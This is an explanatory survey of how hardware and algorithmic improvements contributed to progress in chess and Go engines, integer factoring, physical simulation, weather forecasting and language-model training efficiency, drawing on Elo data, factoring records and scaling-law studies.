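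The Elo scale is also logarithmic. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, point out that a fixed gain in Elo multiplies a player's underlying strength by a fixed factor. Each 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a gain of 50 points a year multiplies them by about 1.33 annually. Steady progress in Elo can still look abrupt to spectators. At 50 points a year, a program takes 16 years to go from scoring 9 percent against the world champion to scoring 91 percent, but the news covers the single match in which it passes 50 percent.

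### How an engine chooses a move

A chess engine looks ahead through a tree of possible moves and replies, gives each final position a score, and works backwards, assuming that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the engine. Traditional scores are in hundredths of a pawn. A knight is worth 300 to 350 and a rook about 500, with adjustments for factors such as king safety.

Most of the skill lies in skipping parts of the tree. Suppose the engine finds that move A leaves it three pawns ahead after the opponent's best reply. It then tries move B, and the first reply it examines leaves it only two pawns ahead. The opponent might have a better reply, but B can't be worth more than two pawns, so the engine drops it without examining the other replies. This technique, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the engine's choice.

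A typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves. Regan estimates that alpha-beta pruning cuts the effective number to about 6. Riskier shortcuts bring it below 2. For example, an engine can search the moves that look less promising to a smaller depth, at the risk of overlooking a deep checkmate. With a budget of 1.8 billion positions, the effect is roughly:

| Effective choices per move | Moves ahead, counting both players |
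|---|---|
| 35 (no pruning) | 6 |
| 6 | 12 |
| 2 | 31 |

The last row overstates the difference somewhat, since the engine searches many lines less deeply. But an engine without pruning would have to examine about 10^48 positions to look 31 moves ahead, more than any computer ever could.

### Compute and playing strength

Searching one more move ahead multiplies the work by the number of choices at each move, so search depth grows with the logarithm of compute. If each extra move adds a fixed number of Elo points, playing strength also grows with the logarithm of compute.

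*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) found that, historically, programs with ten times more compute were rated 242 points higher in chess and 246 points higher in Go. Differences in compute accounted for 88 percent of the variation in strength among chess programs and 49 percent among Go programs.

However, chess software improved over the same years as the computers, and a comparison based on compute alone gives compute the credit for both. A cleaner test is to slow down a single program. An experimenter writing as Hippke did this with Stockfish 8 in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, halving its search budget twelve times. Some of the results were:

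| Positions searched per move | Elo rating | Points lost at the next halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | 14 |
| 2.2 million | 3,240 | 35 |
| 273,000 | 3,030 | 53 |
| 34,000 | 2,716 | 277 |
| 8,500 | 2,238 | 335 |

The individual losses are noisy, but the curve clearly flattens. A tenfold increase in compute adds about 840 points at the bottom of the range and about 73 at the top. The historical figure of 242 therefore can't be used to predict how much a faster computer would improve any particular program.

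One reason for the flattening is that good players can force draws. If an engine could draw one game in ten against a perfect opponent and lost the rest, its expected score would be 5 percent. That corresponds to a rating deficit of 511 points, so perfect play could rate at most 511 points higher. If the engine could draw half its games, the limit would be 191 points. Regan, who makes this argument, expects the ceiling to be higher in Go because games are longer and a tiny difference separates a win from a loss.

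Tests of Go programs partly support this. In data that Grace collected, doubling the compute of Go programs from 2008 to 2011 added around 100 points, with diminishing returns. But *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) found that the strength of KataGo, a modern engine, rose steadily with the logarithm of its compute, for weak and strong versions of its neural network. Searching 512 continuations per move made the strongest version about 1,760 points better than it was without search.

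### Learned evaluation in chess

For decades, programmers wrote the rules for scoring chess positions by hand. AlphaZero, a 2017 program from Google DeepMind, instead used a neural network that had learned to judge positions by playing against itself. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) reports that it beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Counting each draw as half a point, AlphaZero scored 64 out of 100, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo rating points.

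Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, adopted a small network of its own and was about 130 points stronger than the previous release. Each move changes only part of the network's calculation, so the network runs fast enough for the engine to keep its deep search. Better network designs still bring large gains. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that a new design of about the same size added over 100 points to Leela Chess Zero, another neural engine. By comparison, 14 months of work on Stockfish between versions 16 and 17 added about 46 points.

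Chess engines usually gain about 50 points a year, so each of these advances equaled two or three years of progress. Learned evaluation changed how engines work much more than how fast they improved.

### The jump of 2008

The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against each other on standard computers. The rating of its top program rose fairly smoothly from 1985 to 2007, by about 50 points a year, and then jumped at the end of 2008.

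Deep Rybka 3, a new version of the engine Rybka, had taken the lead. At the same time, the association had switched to test computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and eight times as much memory.

Grace separated the two effects by comparing the Swedish list with two other rating lists. Those lists also showed large jumps when Deep Rybka 3 appeared, although neither had changed its hardware, so the new engine must have caused part of the Swedish jump. The Swedish jump was larger than the other two by roughly 120 points, which was also the average program's gain on the Swedish list. This suggests that the new computers added about 120 points and Rybka the rest. Grace's data from the other two lists contradict Hippke's later suggestion that the jump was an artefact of the Swedish list.

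AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* estimates that the jump was worth about four years of progress at the earlier rate, and finds no jump worth ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. Four years of progress at that rate is about 200 points. Subtracting the 120 points from hardware would leave around 80 for software, or less than two years of progress. The hardware gain was sudden only because the association rarely upgraded its machines. It had been using the old model since at least 2005, so several years of chip improvements reached the list at once.

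Grace found no clear progress between the jump and 2013. Over roughly the next eight years, Stockfish gained 379 points from version 3 to version 13, or about 47 points a year, through software improvements alone.

### The break in Go

Go was much harder for computers than chess. After each player has moved once, there are about 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go. Go also has no equivalent of counting pieces, so programmers struggled to write good rules for scoring positions.

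Go programs improved slowly but fairly regularly. Players measure differences in strength by handicap stones, the free moves that a weaker player gets at the start. Grace found that programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades, though somewhat unevenly. In one series of challenge matches against young players, the handicap that programs needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but didn't fall at all over another three years. The trend is rough because the programs ran on very different computers.

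Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, was an important advance. It evaluates a move by playing many partly random games from the resulting position, and spends more time on the moves that win more often. Programs using it reached roughly 6 dan, a strong amateur level, by 2015, according to *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017). Top professionals could still beat the best programs after giving them a three-stone handicap, according to the University of Alberta's *computer go* page.

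DeepMind's AlphaGo added neural networks to this search. One kind of network suggested promising moves, and another estimated who would win. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016, and the top-ranked Ke Jie 3–0 in May 2017. Google DeepMind (2017) gives approximate ratings for each version. The last column converts them to years of progress, using the European rating system's rule that one stone equals 100 points:

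| Program | Elo rating | Lead over Crazy Stone | Years at one stone a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone, an earlier program | 1,900 | – | – |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,100 | 1,200 | 12 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,700 | 1,800 | 18 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,800 | 2,900 | 29 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Over 5,000 | Over 3,100 | Over 31 |

These numbers are probably too high. Go players regard 100 points per stone as a poor rule of thumb, and matches between versions of the same program can exaggerate differences, as they did for Stockfish. Handicap games avoid the conversion, and Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) reports that the program beat the strongest other programs even after giving them four free moves. The first version was therefore at least four, and perhaps as many as twelve, years ahead of the trend. Experts' expectations fall within this range, since Silver (2016) says people had thought beating a professional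 was at least a decade away.

Extra hardware during play doesn't explain the break. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives a rating just under 3,000 points for the version that ran on 48 processors and 8 graphics chips, and only slightly over 3,000 with 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. The networks alone, without any search, played about as well as the best earlier programs. But they were practical only because graphics chips had become powerful enough to train and run them, so hardware and algorithms both contributed.

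### Christiano's two matches

In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an experiment to find out how much of the progress in chess software is improvement at any scale and how much is adaptation to bigger computers. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* describes two matches between an old engine and a new one:

- The old engine runs on the hardware of its own time. How little compute does the new engine need to beat it?
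- The new engine runs on modern hardware. How much compute does the old engine need to beat it?

The first match measures improvement at the task the old engine was built for. The second also reflects the newer engine's adaptation to large amounts of compute, which the old engine wasn't designed to use. If the two results are similar, adaptation matters little.

Hippke had already collected much of the data for the first match. Christiano compared Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer championship, with Stockfish 8. He chose a version without a neural network because training one uses a great deal of modern compute before the match. He estimated that modern software would have won the 1995 championship with about one-fiftieth of the compute, and that modern hardware would have won it for well under a thousandth of the cost. Software therefore contributed between five and six doublings,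 and hardware at least ten.

The second match suggests almost the opposite. Hippke couldn't easily run the 1995 Fritz with modern testing software, so he used Rebel 6, another strong engine of the 1990s, against Stockfish 13. With the same modern amount of compute, Rebel drew 18 games out of 1,911 and won none, which put it 941 points behind. Running on the modern machine instead of a 1994 Pentium gave it about 200 times more compute but only 274 more points, or 36 per doubling. At that rate it would need another 26 doublings, about 67 million times more compute, to catch up. The true requirement is probably far greater because each doubling helps less than the last, so the old software can't reach modern strength with any practical amount of compute.

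So hardware was the larger factor in reaching the strength of 1995, and software was essential for reaching today's. The advantage of new software also grows with the computing budget. Stockfish 13 could match Rebel running on a modern computer while using 800 times less compute. At 1995 levels the factor was 50, although that comparison used different engines.

Over shorter periods, the contributions of software and hardware are closer. Hippke found that Stockfish 3 needs about 32 times more compute (five doublings) to match Stockfish 13, while affordable processors became about 8 times faster (three doublings) between the two versions.

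Christiano considered the first match especially relevant to how far one AI project could pull ahead of its rivals. A team in 1995 with chess software from 20 years later could have won with a fiftieth of the leader's compute. Even this may overstate what programmers' ideas achieved, because Stockfish's developers use thousands of processor cores to test over 10,000 possible improvements a year, which no team in 1995 could have done.

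### Hardware overhang in chess

A hardware overhang exists when computers are already powerful enough for a task but nobody has written good enough software. Hippke measured the overhang in chess by asking how old a computer could be and still play at Garry Kasparov's level with modern software. Kasparov, then the world champion, lost in 1997 to Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second.

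Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) estimates that Stockfish 8 could have reached Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 PC with a 486 processor. He put the overhang at ten years or slightly more, equivalent to a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute. A year later, he replaced general measures of processor speed with records of how fast Stockfish runs on old machines, which moved the date to 1997. PC programs did not reach that level until about 2006, so the overhang was still roughly nine years.

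The overhang shrinks on very slow machines, where no program can play well, and it also depends on the kind of software. Leela Chess Zero needs about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on an old PC, and large networks may not fit in an old computer's memory. A breakthrough that relies on new kinds of chips would therefore leave a smaller overhang than one that runs on the machines people already own.

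### Whether chess is a fair example

A commenter on Christiano's proposal objected that he had chosen chess for its long history and consistent record, which also make it unrepresentative. A long history implies slow progress, and a consistent record implies that no single breakthrough transformed the field, whereas other problems may go from impossible to easy with one paper.

Christiano replied that he knew of very few such cases among problems people already cared about. He thought chess data looked clean mainly because the measure of performance had stayed the same, whereas researchers in image recognition kept moving to harder tasks. He also argued that machine learning itself advances through many small tricks, and that studying several imperfect examples is better than studying none.

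Go is a difficult case for both of them. It had a consistent measure of strength and decades of fairly steady progress, so anyone choosing examples for their regularity in 2014 could have chosen Go too. AlphaGo then broke the trend on a problem researchers had cared about for almost half a century.

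## Integer factoring and physical simulation

As with chess and Go, progress in integer factoring can be tracked over decades, using the number of digits in the largest hard number anyone has factored. But better factoring methods mostly help with larger numbers, which people attempt only once computers are fast enough. The same is true of many physical simulations, so in both fields it is hard to separate hardware gains from algorithmic ones.

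### How sieves factor numbers

Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply together to give it. RSA encryption, which protects much of the internet, relies on this being hard. An RSA key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who recovers the primes can read messages encrypted with that key. Trying every possible divisor is impractical, since a 100-digit number could require about 10^50 attempts.

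The quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance invented in 1981, looks for two squares whose difference is a multiple of the number. Take 1,649:

- 41² = 1,649 + 32
- 42² = 1,649 + 115
- 43² = 1,649 + 200

Dividing 41² and 43² by 1,649 leaves remainders of 32 and 200. Neither remainder is a square, but 32 × 200 = 80², so (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder when divided by 1,649. Since 41 × 43 = 1,649 + 114, the difference 114² − 80² must be a multiple of 1,649. It equals (114 − 80) × (114 + 80), or 34 × 194. The first number shares the factor 17 with 1,649 and the second shares 97, and 17 × 97 = 1,649.

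For a large number, the program collects many leftovers like 32 and 200, whose prime factors are all small. It then uses a huge table of zeros and ones to find a set of them whose product is a square. The sieve speeds up the collecting because a prime p that divides the leftover at one position in the list also divides the leftover p positions later, so the program can mark every pth entry without dividing.

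Larger leftovers are much less likely to have only small prime factors. The number field sieve, based on a 1988 idea of John Pollard's, uses more complicated algebra to keep the numbers it tests smaller. The number of steps each method needs to factor N is roughly

exp(c × (ln N)^a × (ln ln N)^(1−a))

If a were 1, the steps would grow exponentially with the number of digits, and if a were 0, they would grow polynomially. The quadratic sieve has a = 1/2 and c = 1, while the number field sieve has a = 1/3 and c ≈ 1.92. Ignoring lower-order terms, this gives:

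| Digits | Quadratic sieve | Number field sieve | Gain from the number field sieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 × 10^15 | 7 × 10^15 | 0.3 (slower) |
| 250 | 2 × 10^26 | 7 × 10^23 | 270 |
| 617 (a standard RSA key) | 1.2 × 10^44 | 1.5 × 10^35 | 800 million |

### Steady records and rising compute

Grace's series of factoring records runs from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 by 2010, an average of 5.5 digits a year. Growth has since slowed. The list *Integer Factoring Records* covers records up to 2020, and the anonymous tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) covers the later ones:

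| Number | Digits | Date | Computing used |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-200 | 200 | May 2005 | – |
| RSA-768 | 232 | December 2009 | – |
| RSA-240 | 240 | December 2019 | 900 core-years |
| RSA-250 | 250 | February 2020 | 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 260 | September 2026 | 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 270 | September 2026 | 30 GPU-years |

Some of the names refer to the number of digits and others to the number of bits. From the end of 2009 to September 2026, the record grew by 38 digits, or about 2.3 a year.

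A steady rise in digits requires an exponential rise in computing, better methods, or both. RSA-250 took three times as much computing as RSA-240, although it is ten digits longer. Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on both, expected RSA-260 to take about three times as much as RSA-250, according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* At that rate, with no better method, adding 5.5 digits a year would require about 1.8 times as much computing each year as the year before.

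Grace found that the computing used to set factoring records rose about ten-thousand-fold in the two decades after 1990. Chips that doubled in speed every 18 months would alone provide about that increase. She therefore suggests that the series roughly shows how large a number, in digits, people could factor in a fixed amount of calendar time.

She found it unclear how much of the growth in digits came from hardware, and a rough calculation shows why. By the formula above, going from 112 to 222 digits with the quadratic sieve takes about 100 million times as many steps. If computing rose by a factor of 10,000, better methods and programming must have supplied another factor of 10,000. But by the two formulas, switching to the number field sieve reduces the steps at 222 digits by a factor of only about 80. The rest could be better programming or an error caused by terms the formulas leave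 out.

The record-setters' switch from the quadratic sieve to the number field sieve in the mid-1990s also didn't cause an obvious jump. At the size where a new method overtakes an old one, the two take the same computing time, and the new method's advantage grows only as the numbers get longer. This fits a suggestion Hanson added to his Overcoming Bias post, that faster hardware may let people gradually switch to known algorithms with higher overheads. In that case, a change of method looks like smooth progress, and that progress requires both the hardware and the algorithm.

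The 2026 records also used the number field sieve, but ran it on graphics processors (GPUs). Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260 with an AI-assisted version of existing software. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) reports factoring that number with Anthropic's model Claude on 19 September. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Claude helped adapt existing factoring software to GPUs, and the run took ten days. A GPU-year can't be converted directly into core-years, so these figures don't show how much more efficient factoring became. It's also unclear whether the improvement came from the hardware or the software, because the old program couldn't use GPUs and the new one needs them.

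This approach is still far from breaking standard 2,048-bit keys. Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that breaking one would take roughly 10 billion times more effort than factoring RSA-260. Breaking an older 1,024-bit key would take only about 30 times the work of factoring RSA-896. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that in November 2026 Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found a cheaper way to factor keys of that size.

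### A new proof and an undisclosed discovery

In factoring, proofs about step counts have lagged behind practice. The formula for the number field sieve relied on unproved assumptions, and the best proven result, from 1992, had a = 1/2. On 25 November 2026, Google's AI system Cogentic proved that a = 1/3 is achievable without such assumptions (Faisal, 2026, *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*). This would count as an enormous improvement in a survey of proven step counts, but it doesn't make factoring any faster. Recommended key lengths were already based on the assumption that the formula was right (BigGo Finance, 2026, *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA*).

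A practical breakthrough may also have gone unpublished. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not publish their methods or name the affected systems, and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

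After a briefing on the discovery, Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that it affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common basis for encryption (Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). If the discovery includes a much faster way to factor, the public factoring records now understate what is possible, and their decades of steady growth in digits showed no sign of it.

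### Shor's algorithm and the missing quantum computer

In 1994 Peter Shor found a method that factors numbers in polynomial time, but it needs a quantum computer. The method turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, it can use the powers of 2. Their remainders after division by 15 are 2, 4, 8, 1 and then repeat, so the pattern has length 4. Raising 2 to half that length gives 2² = 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15.

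For a large number, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find by listing remainders. A quantum computer can put a huge number of exponents into one combined state, then apply a quantum version of the Fourier transform to find the pattern's length. If a starting number fails, the program tries another.

The number of steps in Shor's algorithm grows roughly with the cube of the key length. Doubling a key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits therefore requires about 8 times as much work, whereas the number field sieve needs about a billion times as much. This change of complexity class has not affected the factoring records because nobody has built a large enough quantum computer. Cook notes that quantum computers cannot yet factor even 21 "without cheating".

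The algorithm has kept improving anyway. Quantum bits, or qubits, make frequent errors, so a computer needs many physical qubits to imitate one reliable qubit. Estimates of the number needed to break a 2,048-bit key have fallen quickly:

| Year of estimate | Physical qubits needed |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 20 million |
| 2025 | Under 1 million |
| February 2026 | Under 100,000 |

Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå produced the first estimate, and Gidney the second. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) gives the third, using a type of error correction that needs fewer qubits. The qubit requirement fell about 200-fold in seven years, purely through better designs. However, the estimates rest on different hardware assumptions, and designs with fewer qubits often take longer to run. The second estimate is for a run of almost a week, compared with eight hours for the first.

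If the necessary hardware arrives, quantum computers could go from factoring the number 21 to factoring full-size cryptographic keys within a few years. The jump would look sudden in the factoring records, even though the method is more than 30 years old and published estimates of the number of qubits required have been falling.

### Speedups in physical simulation

The most impressive algorithmic gains outside optimisation come from physics. Grace quotes the claim about magnetic spin models from a 2004 report on scientific computing, and Hanson's post quotes the other two:

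| Simulation | Period | Hardware gain | Algorithmic gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic spin models | 1970–1995 | 1,000 | 10 million |
| Sparse linear systems | 25 years | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Many-body problem | 30 years | 10 million | 10 billion |

In all three cases, much of the gain probably depends on the size of the simulation. A spin model is a grid of tiny magnets that tend to align with their neighbours. Early programs flipped one magnet at a time, which works badly near the temperature where large aligned regions form, because one flip barely changes a region. Methods from the late 1980s flip a whole cluster at once. Near that temperature, the number of passes required grows with roughly the square of the grid's width under the older method, but only slightly under the newer one. Ignoring constants, the gain is about 10,000-fold for a grid 100 magnets wide and a millionfold for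 one 1,000 wide.

Sparse linear systems are sets of equations in which each unknown is linked to only a few others, just as the temperature at one point in a block of metal depends on the temperatures at neighbouring points. For a cube with n points along each side, a standard elimination method takes about n⁷ steps. Multigrid methods, which correct large-scale errors on a coarse grid before filling in the detail, take about n³ steps, so they are about a million times faster when n is 32 and 17 million times faster when n is 64.

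In the many-body problem, a program calculates how objects such as stars pull on one another. Calculating the pull between each pair separately means handling about 500 billion pairs for a million stars. Newer methods treat a distant group of stars as a single mass, so the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the number of stars. This change alone would produce a 10-billion-fold gain only in a simulation of about 10 billion objects. None of the three claims comes with a reference point, so they can't be compared with one another or with the gains in other fields.

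The hardware figures are also inconsistent, implying that computer speed doubled every 30 months in the first row, every 23 in the second and every 15 in the third. All three examples are probably subject to the selection effects described earlier, since people quote them to show how much algorithms matter.

Magnetic fusion simulations had smaller algorithmic gains. Grace reproduces a chart from the same 2004 report in which software contributed about as much to the simulations' effective speed as hardware did. The chart has little explanation, so it isn't clear whether its jumps reflect sudden advances or just the dates when someone measured progress. The same selection effects probably apply to this example.

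### Learned models in weather forecasting

Weather forecasting is a better test because forecasters publish predictions in advance and then compare them with the actual weather. Traditional models divide the atmosphere into a grid and use the laws of physics to calculate how each cell changes over the next few minutes, then repeat. Forecasts improved through a combination of faster computers, more observations and better methods. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) puts the gain at about one day per decade, meaning that a six-day forecast was as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier.

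Learned weather models are neural networks trained on decades of past weather. They predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one, usually several hours ahead at a time, without solving the physical equations. They still depend on physical models, since most of their training data comes from combining past observations with such a model.

The clearest recent gains are in hurricane forecasting. Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Weather forecasts in general used to take about ten years to improve by one day. Learned models became competitive with the best physical models around 2023, so this gain came roughly three times as fast.

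That comparison is rough because hurricane forecasts may not have improved at the general rate. The result also doesn't show that forecasts of rain or temperature have gained a day.

The improvement was uneven even for hurricanes. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) compared DeepMind's model with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts up to 6 September of the 2026 season. The model predicted storms' paths up to 30 percent better at five days, but predicted their strength only about as well. The comparison covers part of one season, and it may understate the model's advantage over older methods because the center's forecasters have used AI models since June 2025.

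## Algorithmic efficiency in neural networks

Training a neural network such as a language model can take an enormous amount of computing. Estimates of how quickly better methods reduce that amount range from about 2-fold to 60-fold a year. They differ partly because some of the gains depend on scale, appearing modest in small experiments and huge in the largest training runs, and partly because researchers use "efficiency" for several different quantities.

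### Training compute, loss and scaling laws

A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program repeatedly shows the network examples and adjusts the parameters to improve its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. For a language model, it is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

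Pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, teaches a language model to predict the next token. The model gives every possible token a probability, and its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 25 percent would have a loss of 1.39, and at 50 percent the loss would be 0.69. A lower loss is better, but text is partly unpredictable, so no model can get below a minimum above zero, called the irreducible loss.

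As compute grows, loss tends to follow a simple curve, known as a scaling law:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, E is the irreducible loss, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants that depend on the method. If α is 0.093, ten times as much compute removes only about 19 percent of the loss above E, and halving that excess takes about 1,700 times as much.

Researchers can compare an old method with a new one in two ways. They can fix the loss and compare the compute each method needs to reach it, which gives the compute-equivalent gain, or they can fix the compute and compare the losses. Most estimates fix the loss because the result is a factor that can be compared with hardware gains.

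### Early estimates

Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold gain in image recognition efficiency between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Erdil and Besiroglu used a statistical model to estimate a doubling time of nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year. Ho and colleagues applied a similar model to language models and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of about 2.8-fold a year.

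The total usually quoted from Ho and colleagues' work is a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. This is lower than the yearly rate implies, since halving the compute needed every eight months for eleven full years would give a gain of over 90,000-fold. Either gain is enormous, which raises the question of which inventions were responsible.

### Removing improvements one at a time

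In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replaced individual improvements in a small modern Transformer with older equivalents and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. The improvements included better ways to represent word order, keep numbers inside the network in a stable range, and adjust the size of each training step.

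Most of these gave a gain of less than 1.5-fold each, a few approached or exceeded 2-fold, and together they gave less than 10-fold. The researchers also compared the modern Transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading design for language before 2017. The total gain over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at about 10¹⁵ operations.

They had not tested every known improvement, so they took estimates for three others from the literature:

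- 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token
- 3-fold for better datasets
- 1.6-fold for better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens

Multiplying everything gives about 76-fold, which is still 290 times less than 22,000-fold.

### Why the Transformer's advantage grows

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary of what it has read. A Transformer can look back directly at every earlier token within its window. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes and fitted a scaling law to each:

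- LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)
- Modern Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The Transformer has the larger constant, which is a disadvantage, but its loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal shows how much compute the LSTM needs to match a Transformer trained with C operations. The ratio between the two amounts is about

(39.7/86.2)^(1/0.067) × C^(0.093/0.067 − 1)

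The exponent on C is about 0.39, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. The equations give:

| Training compute | LSTM loss | Transformer loss | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 5.82 | 5.37 | 6 |
| 10¹⁶ | 5.26 | 4.70 | 15 |
| 10¹⁷ | 4.78 | 4.16 | 37 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.21 | 2.66 | 3,600 |

The last row is the budget that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023. Their figure for it is 3,360-fold, which differs slightly from the one in the table because the published exponents are rounded.

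The table also shows how much the choice of measure matters. At fixed compute, the Transformer's lead in loss is about 0.55 in both the second row and the last. But to close that gap, the LSTM needs 15 times more compute at the smaller scale and thousands of times more at the larger one, because its loss curve is much flatter there.

The 3,360-fold total breaks down as follows. The last column counts doublings, since the gains multiply:

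| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of all doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better split of compute between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other tested improvements | 2.6 | 12% |

The middle row shows a change in how developers divide compute between model size and data. A rule published in 2020 recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. A 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla concluded that developers should have been adding much more data. With a thousand times more compute, a developer following the 2020 rule would train a model about 155 times larger on 6.5 times more text, while one following the 2022 rule would train a model about 23 times larger on 44 times more text.

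This gain also depends on scale. By the same formula, it is 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² operations and about 46-fold at 10²⁵. This gain and the switch to the Transformer together account for 88 percent of the doublings. Only the remaining 12 percent came from improvements that help about equally at every scale.

### How reliable the 3,360-fold figure is

Gundlach and colleagues estimated the total at 6,930-fold in the first version of their paper, from November 2025, and cut it by about half in the 2026 revision. This raised the unexplained part of Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold estimate from about 3-fold to 6.5-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data and tokenizers, errors in their exponents, and many small innovations could account for it. Their literature-based estimates for data and tokenizers multiply to 4.8-fold, which would explain most of the gap.

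This revision is small compared with the uncertainty. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had about 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. The 2023 figure therefore extends the fitted curves to roughly 100,000 times more compute than the experiments used. Varying the difference between the two exponents by up to 25 percent in either direction, while holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. That range includes the original 22,000-fold estimate.

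The LSTM curve is less reliable than the Transformer curve, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might give LSTMs a steeper curve and shrink the Transformer's advantage. Something similar happened with optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's parameters. Researchers long thought that an older optimizer was much worse than a newer one for Transformers, but later work found only a small gap when the settings were right.

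The researchers took some steps to be fair to the LSTM. They tuned its learning rate separately and tested a two-layer version, which performed worse than the one-layer version at every size. The evidence that the gains depend on scale therefore seems much stronger than the evidence for their exact total.

Counting operations also misses improvements that make training more reliable or make the same operations run faster on chips. It leaves out improvements made after pretraining too. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to using about ten times more pretraining compute. These models also cost much more to run.

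### The contribution of better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their networks on the same dataset, so they could not measure gains from better text. Patel and Han (2026) measured these gains in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They collected a public training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of the two, much as other researchers have tested combinations of solvers and machines.

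Patel and Han compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because the models had learned from different kinds of text and comparing their loss on a fixed text would have been unfair. With 10¹⁹ operations of training compute, better data had produced a 12-fold gain (about 51 percent a year) and better models a 3.7-fold gain (about 24 percent a year). The two barely interacted, so a developer could get most of the benefit of a new dataset by training an older model on it.

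The main dataset from 2019 contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, developers were starting from scrapes of the whole internet and training separate programs to pick out the text most likely to improve a model.

This result is compatible with the Transformer's importance, since the comparison starts two years after its invention. The modest gain from better models is also consistent with the 2.6-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues found for later improvements. But the result means that a large part of what statistical studies call algorithmic progress may come from better training text.

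Patel and Han give two reasons not to apply their ratio to the largest models. First, small models have little capacity, so they benefit most from carefully selected text, whereas a large model may do better with a bigger dataset of lower average quality. Second, many improvements to models prevented training from breaking down as networks grew, which made larger compute budgets usable. These improvements were not meant to save compute, and a test at 10¹⁹ operations captures almost none of their benefit.

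### Yearly estimates from 2-fold to 60-fold

Several well-known estimates seem to agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three: a halving time of eight months from Ho and colleagues, a guess of about 4-fold a year from Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, and about 3-fold a year from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) in *The Price of Progress*. All three imply halving times of six to eight months.

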